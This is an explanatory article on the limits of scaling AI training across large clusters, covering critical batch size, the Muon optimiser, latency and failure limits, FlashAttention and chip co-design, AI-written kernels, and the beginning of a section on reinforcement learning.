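Suppose a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that each update takes the same time. Raising the batch size from a ninth of the critical size to the critical size takes nine times as many chips, makes the run five times faster and uses 1.8 times as much compute. Another ninefold increase makes the run only 1.8 times faster and uses five times as much compute.

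To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on eight tasks at many batch sizes, choosing the learning rate separately for each. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a network that compresses photographs of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for agents playing the video game Dota 2. For the full version of Dota, they used the existing project's batch size as a lower bound, because varying it would have taken too much compute. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude.

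The critical batch size also rose during training, typically by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) suggests this is because a few pictures are enough to show the edges and textures an image classifier learns first, while many more pictures add new information when it later learns whole objects.

### ImageNet in an hour

Researchers had already been increasing batch sizes by trial and error. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook described training an image-recognition network on ImageNet in one hour with 256 GPUs. Their batches held 8,192 images, 32 times the usual 256, and the network was as accurate as one trained on small batches. The team also multiplied the learning rate by 32, so that one large step would cover roughly the distance of 32 small ones. They raised the rate gradually at the start of training, when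 the weights change fastest. Other groups soon trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 64,000. McCandlish and colleagues, who did not use the newest techniques for setting the learning rate, measured a lower critical batch size of about 15,000.

Some researchers had found that networks trained on large batches did worse on new data even when their training error was low. Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google tested this in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* by training 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm. They retuned the settings for every batch size and counted the updates each model needed to reach a set error on unseen data. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates, then helped less, and finally did not help at all. The batch size at which the gains faded varied greatly between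 combinations. With proper tuning, large batches did not make results on new data worse, so the earlier findings probably came from using settings chosen for small batches.

The training algorithm also affects the limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* that critical batch sizes were much larger with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, than with plain gradient descent. Better algorithms could therefore let a training run use more chips, and language models gave researchers a strong reason to look for such algorithms.

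### Language models and the amount of training data

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the updates each needed to reach a target error. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size that needs at most 20% more updates than perfect scaling would. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, under which a run at the critical batch size processes twice the minimum data. By the 2018 formula, a 20% overhead occurs at a fifth of the 2018 critical batch size.

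They then separated the effect of model size from that of data. With N as the number of parameters in millions, and batches measured in sequences of 512 tokens, the fitted curves were:

data growing in proportion to the model: 93.2 × N^0.47

data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens: 621 × N^0.087

A model eight times larger, trained on eight times as much data, can therefore use batches about 2.7 times as large. If only the model grows, the batches can be 1.2 times as large. In another test, a 302-million-parameter model also had a higher critical batch size when trained for longer. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) uses a different formula and also finds that the relation between batch size and the number of updates depends mainly on the amount of data.

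More data therefore allows more chips to work in parallel, but the run still gets longer. Ten times the data roughly triples the critical batch size, so the number of updates that must run in order grows by a factor of about 3.4. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the curve for data as 22.9 × D^0.47, which matches the other two if D is in millions of tokens. For the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, this curve predicts a critical batch size of about 28 million tokens, somewhat above the 16 million that Meta used. That is a long extrapolation, because the curve is based on runs of at most about 25 billion tokens.

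In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured this limit directly during training. They continued training from saved checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, trying several batch sizes from each checkpoint. The critical batch size was the largest one whose error, after 2 billion more tokens, was within 0.01 of the error with smaller batches. It began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The curves for the two models looked alike, which supports the finding that model size matters little.

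In this test, the gradient noise scale underestimated the measured limit by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam and its successors. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore uses gradient noise only as an intuition for why returns diminish, not to calculate where they do.

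If the limit starts low and rises, a run can start with small batches and enlarge them. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1B model this way on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch after 168 billion and again after 503 billion. They compared it with runs at a fixed batch size, and finished all three with a further 50 billion tokens at a falling learning rate:

| Batch size (documents) | Updates saved | Final training error | Error on benchmark answers |
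|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

The gradual schedule had the lowest training error, though the small batch did slightly better on benchmark questions. The differences are small, and each row is a single run. The last row may be the most useful to a developer with spare chips, because batches that were too large for most of the run raised the training error by only 0.002 and cut the number of updates by three quarters. A batch moderately larger than the critical size wastes some data and compute but still saves time.

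### Muon

Nearly all large language models up to 2024 used AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW treats a grid of weights as a list of separate numbers, while Muon, an optimiser from 2024, treats the grid as a whole. Here is a gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and the direction each optimiser would derive from it in its simplest form:

```
gradient           AdamW        Muon
| 5.05  4.95 |    | 1   1 |    | 1   0 |
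| 4.95  5.05 |    | 1   1 |    | 0   1 |
```

This gradient is 100 times stronger for changes that move both outputs together than for changes that move them apart. AdamW divides each entry by its own typical size, so every entry becomes 1 and the update can only move the two outputs together. Muon gives both kinds of change equal strength. A large batch gives a more accurate estimate of the weaker directions, which may be why an optimiser that follows those directions handles large batches better.

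*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 TPUs. For any given training time, the Muon optimizer reached the target error with less compute than AdamW, another optimizer. In larger models, the ratio of the tokens AdamW needed to the tokens Muon needed stayed level or rose as batches grew. To reach one target error, models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon.

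If the ratio stayed constant as batch size grew, Muon would save data at every batch size without raising the critical batch size. Other evidence suggests that Muon does raise it at least somewhat. *Muon* (2025) reports that the ratio rose with batch size, and that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW overall. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), whose tests included a 320-million-parameter model, found that Muon's critical batch size was comparable to or larger than AdamW's.

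The largest test, NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), covered models of up to 72 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP, a related optimiser, maintained model quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while quality declined with AdamW. This suggests that a model could learn from batches as large as those in NVIDIA's speed tests on 12,288 GPUs. NVIDIA has an interest in showing that very large clusters are useful, but developers have adopted Muon too. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, two leading Chinese open-weight models, were both trained with it.

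The result may depend partly on the type of model. The 72-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that sends each token to 6 of 512 experts, so with even routing each expert processes about 1.2 million of the batch's 100 million tokens. Only the shared layers train on the full batch. A dense model, in which every weight processes every token, might reach its limit at a smaller batch size.

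Muon's work is also harder to divide among GPUs. ZeRO can split AdamW's calculations at any point because AdamW updates each number separately. Muon needs complete grids of numbers to calculate its updates, so Khona and colleagues gave each GPU the optimiser state for whole layers instead of dividing all the state into equal slices.

### Repeated training data

All these measurements apply to training that uses each text once. If developers run out of good new text and train on the same data repeatedly, the best batch size falls. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens as many times as was useful. The best batch had 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens, and gave an error of 2.977, compared with 3.124 for 512 sequences. Two published formulas for single-pass training gave batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7 times as large as the best one.

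The noise in small batches probably stops the model from memorising repeated text, but small batches also require many more updates. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model with small batches on 10 trillion distinct tokens could take more than 20 years. Larger batches become preferable when there is a deadline, but even then, using more GPUs to run a larger batch sometimes produced a worse model than using fewer GPUs with a smaller batch. The models in these experiments were small and trained with AdamW, so it's unclear how much of this applies to leading models.

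### Latency and data movement

Once the batch is as large as it can usefully be, extra chips can only shorten each update. The layers still have to run in order, and each takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 how large a three-month training run could be on this basis. They assumed a dense model with 100 layers, two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and a delay of 9 microseconds for each multiplication, however small. About half of this is the shortest time they measured for a multiplication on an A100, and the rest allows for the network. The steps are:

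1. An update takes at least 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months, or 7.9 million seconds, has room for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model trains on about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, the model has about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

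Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in that time. Current training is nowhere near this limit. The Meta paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts a normal update at about 20 seconds, more than 5,000 times the minimum above.

Utilisation starts to fall much earlier, because of data movement. The three dimensions of a matrix multiplication are the number of tokens and the two sides of the weight grid. Cutting all three in half makes eight pieces, each with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. The more finely engineers divide the work, the more data each chip moves per FLOP. On an H100 with 8-bit numbers, a piece must measure at least about 900 in each dimension for the chip's own memory to move data fast enough to keep the chip busy, and the network between servers is far slower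 than that memory.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this with a program that searches for the fastest combination of parallelism methods. They looked for the size of run at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain:

| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Mixture of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| With a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
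| With NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| With both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Performing 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation takes about six million H100s. The run would cost about $50 billion at the rental price of $3.50 an hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote for September 2024. They estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars, so money may run out before interconnects become the main obstacle.

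### How close are the largest runs?

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their largest models, so the size of the largest runs at the end of 2026 has to be estimated. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the largest run of 2024 at about 10²⁶ FLOP, with growth of 4.2 times a year. Two more years at that rate gives about 1.8 × 10²⁷. Hardware speeds give a similar figure: 200,000 GB300s running for three months at the per-chip speed NVIDIA reached in its test on 12,288 would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest runs are therefore probably about a tenth of the size at which the model predicts a drop in utilisation for dense models. At the same growth rate, they would reach that size in 2028.

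Some of the assumptions already look too pessimistic. In the simplified formula, both limits grow with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. The formula assumes 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers. Llama 3's 16 million tokens and 126 layers would raise the limits about tenfold, and batches of 100 million tokens with 100 layers would raise them about 600-fold. The full simulation let the batch size grow with the sixth root of training compute. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replaced this with a faster rate that DeepSeek had reported, roughly the cube root, the drop in utilisation moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered that optimistic, and doubted that optimisers more complex than Adam would ever be practical for the largest runs. The success of Muon, a fairly simple optimiser of that kind, weakens this doubt.

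The larger NVLink groups in recent systems also help, and are a step towards the table's third row. Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, for which the predicted limit on H100s is over three times higher.

Other changes make the limits tighter. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. At 200 tokens per parameter, the latency barrier falls tenfold, to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because the same number of updates trains a model a tenth of the size. Clusters also span greater distances than before. Meta's network of more than 100,000 GPUs covers several neighbouring buildings, and the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so that only the gradient exchange between copies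 has to travel between buildings.

The critical batch size seems to have risen enough to push the predicted drop in utilisation well beyond 10²⁸ FLOP, though no one has trained a model at that scale. The simulation also assumed that GPUs never fail, but GPU failures have caused the most trouble on existing clusters.

### Failures on 100,000 GPUs

When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it lost less than 10% of its time to restarting the whole job after every failure. Salpekar and colleagues report that a later job on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95–97% of its time training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes. If each restart takes the full 10 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

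| GPUs | After a failure | Time spent training | Equivalent number of GPUs that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | All restart | 95–97% | about 31,000 |
| 100,000 | All restart | 44% | 44,000 |
| 100,000 | One copy of the model restarts | 80% | 80,000 |

With full restarts, tripling the cluster would add only about 40% to its useful output. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have a failure every nine minutes, before a 10-minute restart could finish, so the job would make almost no progress.

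Restarts take longer as the cluster grows, which is part of the problem. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first update after a restart also takes several minutes, because the software has to load data and compile code again. The 18-minute figure is less certain, and the paper describes it both as an estimate and as production data. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, that rate implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. With 10-minute restarts, training would take 80% of the time even without a new method.

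Meta's solution relies on data parallelism, in which the cluster trains several copies of the model, here each spread over thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its copy stops, and the others continue with a smaller batch. When the failed copy restarts, it fetches the current weights from the other copies while they train, and contributes a gradient of zero to the next exchange. It then receives the same summed gradient as the others and makes the same update, so its weights match theirs again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant loss of model quality from the varying batch size, but they extrapolated this from experiments on 256 GPUs.

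Still larger clusters may need redundant computation as well as spare chips. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same portions of data to more than one group of GPUs, so that an update can go ahead when a group fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40–50% compared with keeping full duplicates. But it required two to three times as much computation as training without failures, so more than half the chips' arithmetic would go to protecting against failures.

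Some faults slow a cluster without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Other faults produce wrong numbers without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in Llama 3's training to it, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

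Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers, about 5% of all interruptions, and engineers traced them to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a single expert had suddenly jumped above 10 million, in a model with 2 trillion weights.

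## How do algorithm designers and chip designers adapt to each other?

A new chip takes two to three years to develop, while AI algorithms often change within weeks or months, according to Yazdanbakhsh. Programmers therefore usually adapt first, by rewriting a calculation to suit the chips they have. Chip designers later add circuits for the calculations that have become common, and these circuits create new bottlenecks for programmers to work around. The attention calculation has gone through this cycle several times.

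### FlashAttention

For a text of 1,024 tokens, each attention head produces about a million scores, which take up 2 MB at 16 bits per score. A standard program writes the scores to the GPU's main memory, reads them back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. On an A100, main memory transfers 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. The memory on the processor is about ten times faster, but each of the chip's 108 processor blocks has only 192 KB of it.

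*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided most of this traffic by calculating attention in pieces small enough for on-chip memory. Softmax divides each weight by the sum of its whole row, which isn't available until every key has been processed, so FlashAttention keeps running totals and corrects them as it goes.

Suppose one query has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3 against four keys, whose values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. To keep the numbers simple, this example uses powers of 2 where softmax uses powers of e. Programs subtract the largest score first so that the powers can't become too large to store. The chip loads two keys at a time:

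| Step | Largest score so far | Sum of weights | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block (scores 1 and 2) | 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Rescale by 2²⁻⁴ = ¼ | 4 | 0.375 | 6.25 |
| Add second block (scores 4 and 3) | 4 | 0.375 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.875 | 6.25 + 30 + 20 = 56.25 |

The output is 56.25 / 1.875 = 30, the same as if the chip had processed all four keys together. The method is exact, and the chip never writes the full grid of scores to main memory.

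The backward pass needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention saves only the output and the softmax totals for each row and recalculates the weights from the queries and keys, which adds arithmetic but saves time. Dao and colleagues measured both passes for a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
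| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Moving 40.3 GB takes an A100 at least 20 milliseconds, about half of the standard program's time. How much memory traffic FlashAttention saves depends on the chip. Leaving out constant factors, standard attention's traffic grows with N² for long texts, and FlashAttention's with N²d²/M, where N is the number of tokens, d is the length of each query, and M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory. If M is 50,000, FlashAttention's figure is about a twelfth of standard attention's when d is 64, and about a third when d is 128.

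FlashAttention ran the attention step in GPT-2 up to 7.6 times faster than a standard PyTorch program, and made training as a whole about three times faster than with two popular implementations. BERT-large, a model that reads texts of 512 tokens, trained only 15% faster, but the comparison was with a record-setting program. Earlier approximate forms of attention needed much less arithmetic, but many saved no time in practice because their designers ignored memory traffic.

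### How newer chips moved the bottleneck

Programs this closely fitted to a chip need rewriting when the chip changes. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention-3 reached up to 740 trillion FLOP/s on an H100 with 16-bit numbers, about 75% of the chip's peak. But the PyTorch project explains that FlashAttention-3 could not run on Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, because NVIDIA had replaced the matrix instructions it used.

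Blackwell also changed which part of attention was slowest. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, designed a new version for chips whose parts improve at different rates. The B200 does matrix arithmetic twice as fast per processor block as the H100, but calculates exponentials, which softmax needs, no faster. For a piece with 128 queries and 128 keys, each 128 numbers long, the clock ticks are:

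| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (4 × 128³ FLOP) | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials (128² of them) | 1,024 | 1,024 |

On the B200, the exponentials take as long as the multiplications, although there are 512 times fewer of them than FLOP. FlashAttention-4 deals with this in three ways:

- It processes two pieces in alternation, so that one uses the matrix circuits while the other goes through softmax.
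- It calculates 10–25% of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits, using a cubic polynomial. The approximation is less accurate than the dedicated circuit, but rounding the result to 16 bits causes a much larger error anyway.
- It skips the rescaling step unless the largest score has risen enough to change the totals by a factor of more than 256. In the example above, the factor was only 4, so the program would have kept the old reference score and still reached 30.

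FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of the chip's peak, and Zadouri and colleagues found it up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on it by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases, though their forward pass was 1.5% slower for the kind of attention that language models use.

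The next chip, the B300, calculates exponentials twice as fast. NVIDIA presents this as a direct response to the softmax bottleneck and reports about 35% more forward-pass throughput with 8-bit numbers in a test based on DeepSeek-V3. Some of that gain probably comes from the B300's peak 8-bit speed, which is also 11% higher.

### Matrix units and smaller numbers

NVIDIA's Tensor Cores are the clearest case of algorithms changing chips. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, so it uses each number many times after loading it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks uses each number four times, and multiplying two 128 × 128 blocks uses each number 128 times. The chip therefore spends less of its time and energy fetching data and instructions. This helps only programs that consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, as neural networks do. Scientific simulations often need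 64-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed on NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs doubled every 2.1 to 3.8 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years.

Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data movement. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors better than most programs, because gradients are noisy anyway. But a 4-bit number has only 16 patterns, so chips that use 4-bit numbers store a shared scale for each small group of them. One common format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. With a scale of 0.01, a chip would store 0.011, 0.024 and −0.06 as 1, 2 and −6, and read them back as 0.01, 0.02 and −0.06.

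Developers keep more digits where small errors would add up. During DeepSeek-V4's training, for instance, the chips exchanged the experts' gradients as 16-bit numbers, which halved the traffic, but added them up at 32 bits. They rounded up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that the errors tended to cancel out. In a later stage of training, the developers also adapted the experts to 4-bit weights. This saves memory but no arithmetic time yet, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

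To see how much of the progress in chips comes from smaller numbers, compare peak speeds in the same format. *Attn-QAT* (2026) lists them in trillions of FLOP/s:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | none |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| B300 | about 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 |

The B300 also reaches 15,000 trillion FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, according to NVIDIA. That is 48 times the A100's 16-bit speed, but the B300 is only about 8 times as fast as the A100 when both use 16-bit numbers. The remaining factor of 6 comes from the shorter numbers. Estimates that compare speeds across different number formats, such as the popular "Huang's law", give nearly double the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

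Even the factor of 8 comes partly from using more silicon, not just better silicon. A Blackwell GPU joins two large dies (pieces of silicon), while the H100 has one. Per die, the B200's 16-bit speed is only about 14% higher than the H100's. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, again improves most in short formats. Its listed speed is 3.5 times the B300's at 8 bits, but 1.6 times at 16 bits.

Training speeds up by less than the chips' peak speed does. In Hu's test, for example, 4-bit numbers only doubled training speed. Attn-QAT found that on a B200, attention with a 4-bit second multiplication was slower than the 16-bit version on long texts, because softmax was the bottleneck and converting the weights to 4 bits added work. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) also found that softmax is the slowest stage below 8 bits. Programmers are adapting again. *FLAMIA* (2026),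 a set of 4-bit and 8-bit attention programs for training, calculates exponentials by directly manipulating the numbers' bits.

### Linked racks and DeepSeek-V4's bandwidth rule

Tensor and expert parallelism exchange data inside every layer, so they work best among chips with fast links. Beam has 501 billion parameters and needs about 8 TB of memory during training, at 16 bytes per parameter. A server with eight H100s has only 0.64 TB, so most of the model would have to be on other servers, connected by slower links. A rack of 72 B300s has more than 20 TB, enough to hold the whole model within one NVLink group. NVIDIA markets Blackwell specifically for large language models and mixtures of experts.

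How fast do these links need to be? DeepSeek-V4's developers worked this out for their own model. As with memory traffic, communication that overlaps with arithmetic adds no time as long as it finishes first. Let C be the chip's speed in FLOP/s and B its link bandwidth in bytes per second:

communication bytes / B ≤ arithmetic FLOP / C

which is the same as

C / B ≤ arithmetic FLOP / communication bytes

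Now take one token going to one expert. The token is a row of h numbers, and the expert has three grids of weights, each h × d, where d is the expert's width. Each multiplication takes 2hd FLOP, so the expert does 6hd in total. The token travels to the expert as 8-bit numbers (h bytes), and the result returns as 16-bit numbers (2h bytes), making 3h bytes. The limit is therefore:

6hd / 3h = 2d = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 FLOP per byte

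A chip that performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s needs 10¹⁵ / 6,144 bytes per second, or about 163 GB/s. The length of the token's row cancels out, because a longer row increases the arithmetic and the communication equally. The expert's width doesn't cancel, so the limit applies only to models with experts of this width that send numbers in these formats:

| Design | Limit (FLOP per byte) | Bandwidth needed at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s |
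|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,144 | 163 GB/s |
| Experts half as wide | 3,072 | 326 GB/s |
| 16-bit numbers in both directions | 4,608 | 217 GB/s |

At its peak 8-bit speed, a B300 needs about 814 GB/s of bandwidth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. NVLink provides 900 GB/s in each direction on Blackwell, which is just enough. If the experts were half as wide, the chip would need 1,628 GB/s and be idle part of the time. The formula also assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly and that delays in starting each transfer are negligible.

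To overlap communication with arithmetic, DeepSeek-V4's developers divided the experts into small groups, or waves. While a chip calculates one wave, it receives tokens for the next and sends back results from the previous one. When running models, this was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as well-optimised programs that ran these steps separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast on tasks that need quick responses. If communication and arithmetic had previously taken turns, overlapping them could at most double the speed, so the best result is close to the limit. The developers tested the method on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. These figures are for running a model, so training might gain less.

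DeepSeek-V4's developers also used the rule to advise chip makers. They argue that once links are fast enough to hide communication, more bandwidth brings diminishing returns and the silicon is better used for something else. DeepSeek adapted its previous model to export-restricted chips, so it has its own reasons to design for modest links. The advice would be worse for a company whose models have narrower experts. The developers also asked for more power headroom, because a chip that calculates, reads memory and communicates all at once can reach its power limit and slow down. They proposed replacing the nonlinear function inside each expert with one that needs no exponentials or division.

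### AI systems that write chip code and help design chips

AI systems now do some of this adaptation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system works well on kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a chip, because a computer can test a kernel's correctness and speed.

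AlphaEvolve sped up one matrix multiplication kernel used for Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5% and found a way of assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These gains were modest, but kernel work that had taken experts weeks took days of automated experiments.

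The most detailed later test comes from NVIDIA. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 the manuals for Blackwell, the code of FlashAttention-4 and a week to write a faster attention kernel. Without human help, the agent tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The best reached 1,668 trillion FLOP/s on a B200. It was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's library, both of which experts had tuned over months. The differences were within measurement noise on shorter texts without the mask that hides later tokens. The agent took another 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to a variant of attention in which several heads share keys and values.

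AI systems also help design chips. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit, and engineers put the new version into a TPU after checking that it still gave correct results. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described the design as "counterintuitive yet efficient" in a Google DeepMind (2026) update. Neither account gives the gain in speed or power.

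In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that the company's AI system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection". AI agents also designed a CPU called Frostbite, which did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple type of CPU core, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). On 15 workloads without AI tuning, it did 3.83 times as much. These results come from tests before manufacture, so a finished chip could perform differently.

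For large companies, the main benefit of designing chips with AI may so far be faster development. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, reports that AI is cutting chip design from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI and Broadcom sent to manufacturing after about nine months. Nobody has published a comparison that separates AI's contribution from the engineers'. Uko's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also working with Synopsys, a maker of chip design software, on a model that can operate such software.

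### Does co-design lock in the transformer?

When chip makers optimise for transformers, they deliberately choose which kind of model wins the hardware lottery, perhaps at the expense of a better one. Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds. These models might prove better in the long run, but they lack efficient hardware.

Yazdanbakhsh proposes building more flexible chips, even if they are somewhat less efficient, funding a wider range of designs, and speeding up chip development. AI-assisted design could help speed up development. But even a nine-month design cycle is slow compared with algorithms that change every few weeks, and a company that can design chips faster may just build transformer chips more often.

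Matrix units speed up any method built from large matrix multiplications, not just transformers. This includes the linear attention in today's hybrid models. Methods that consist of many small or sequential steps are at a much greater disadvantage.

Part of the transformer's advantage also comes from software, which is easier to change than chips. When Chen and colleagues used their agent on Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, it produced kernels up to 4.1 times as fast as those in a widely used library. On standard attention, the agent had earlier gained at most 10.5% over FlashAttention-4. The larger gain suggests that Gated DeltaNet's existing kernels were less well optimised, and that earlier comparisons may have understated its speed. If agents can write good kernels for new methods in days, researchers can test unusual ideas without first spending months on optimisation, as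 long as the ideas suit the chip's matrix units.

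## Do reinforcement learning and long reasoning use large clusters differently?

In the training runs described so far, the model learns from existing text, so the chips can process every position at once. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

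### The reinforcement learning loop

In each round, the model generates several attempts at each of many problems, a program scores them, and the trainer changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Khatri and colleagues' basic set-up has 48 maths problems per round and 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. A common method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

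advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

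The 768 attempts don't depend on each other, so separate copies of the model can generate them at the same time, but within an attempt, each token depends on the ones before it. A chip that generates only a few attempts at once spends most of its time loading weights from memory. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that generating four times as many attempts on the same chips took only 1.74 times as long. Updating the model on twice as many attempts took about twice as long, because training already kept the chips busy.

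### How a few long attempts leave most chips idle

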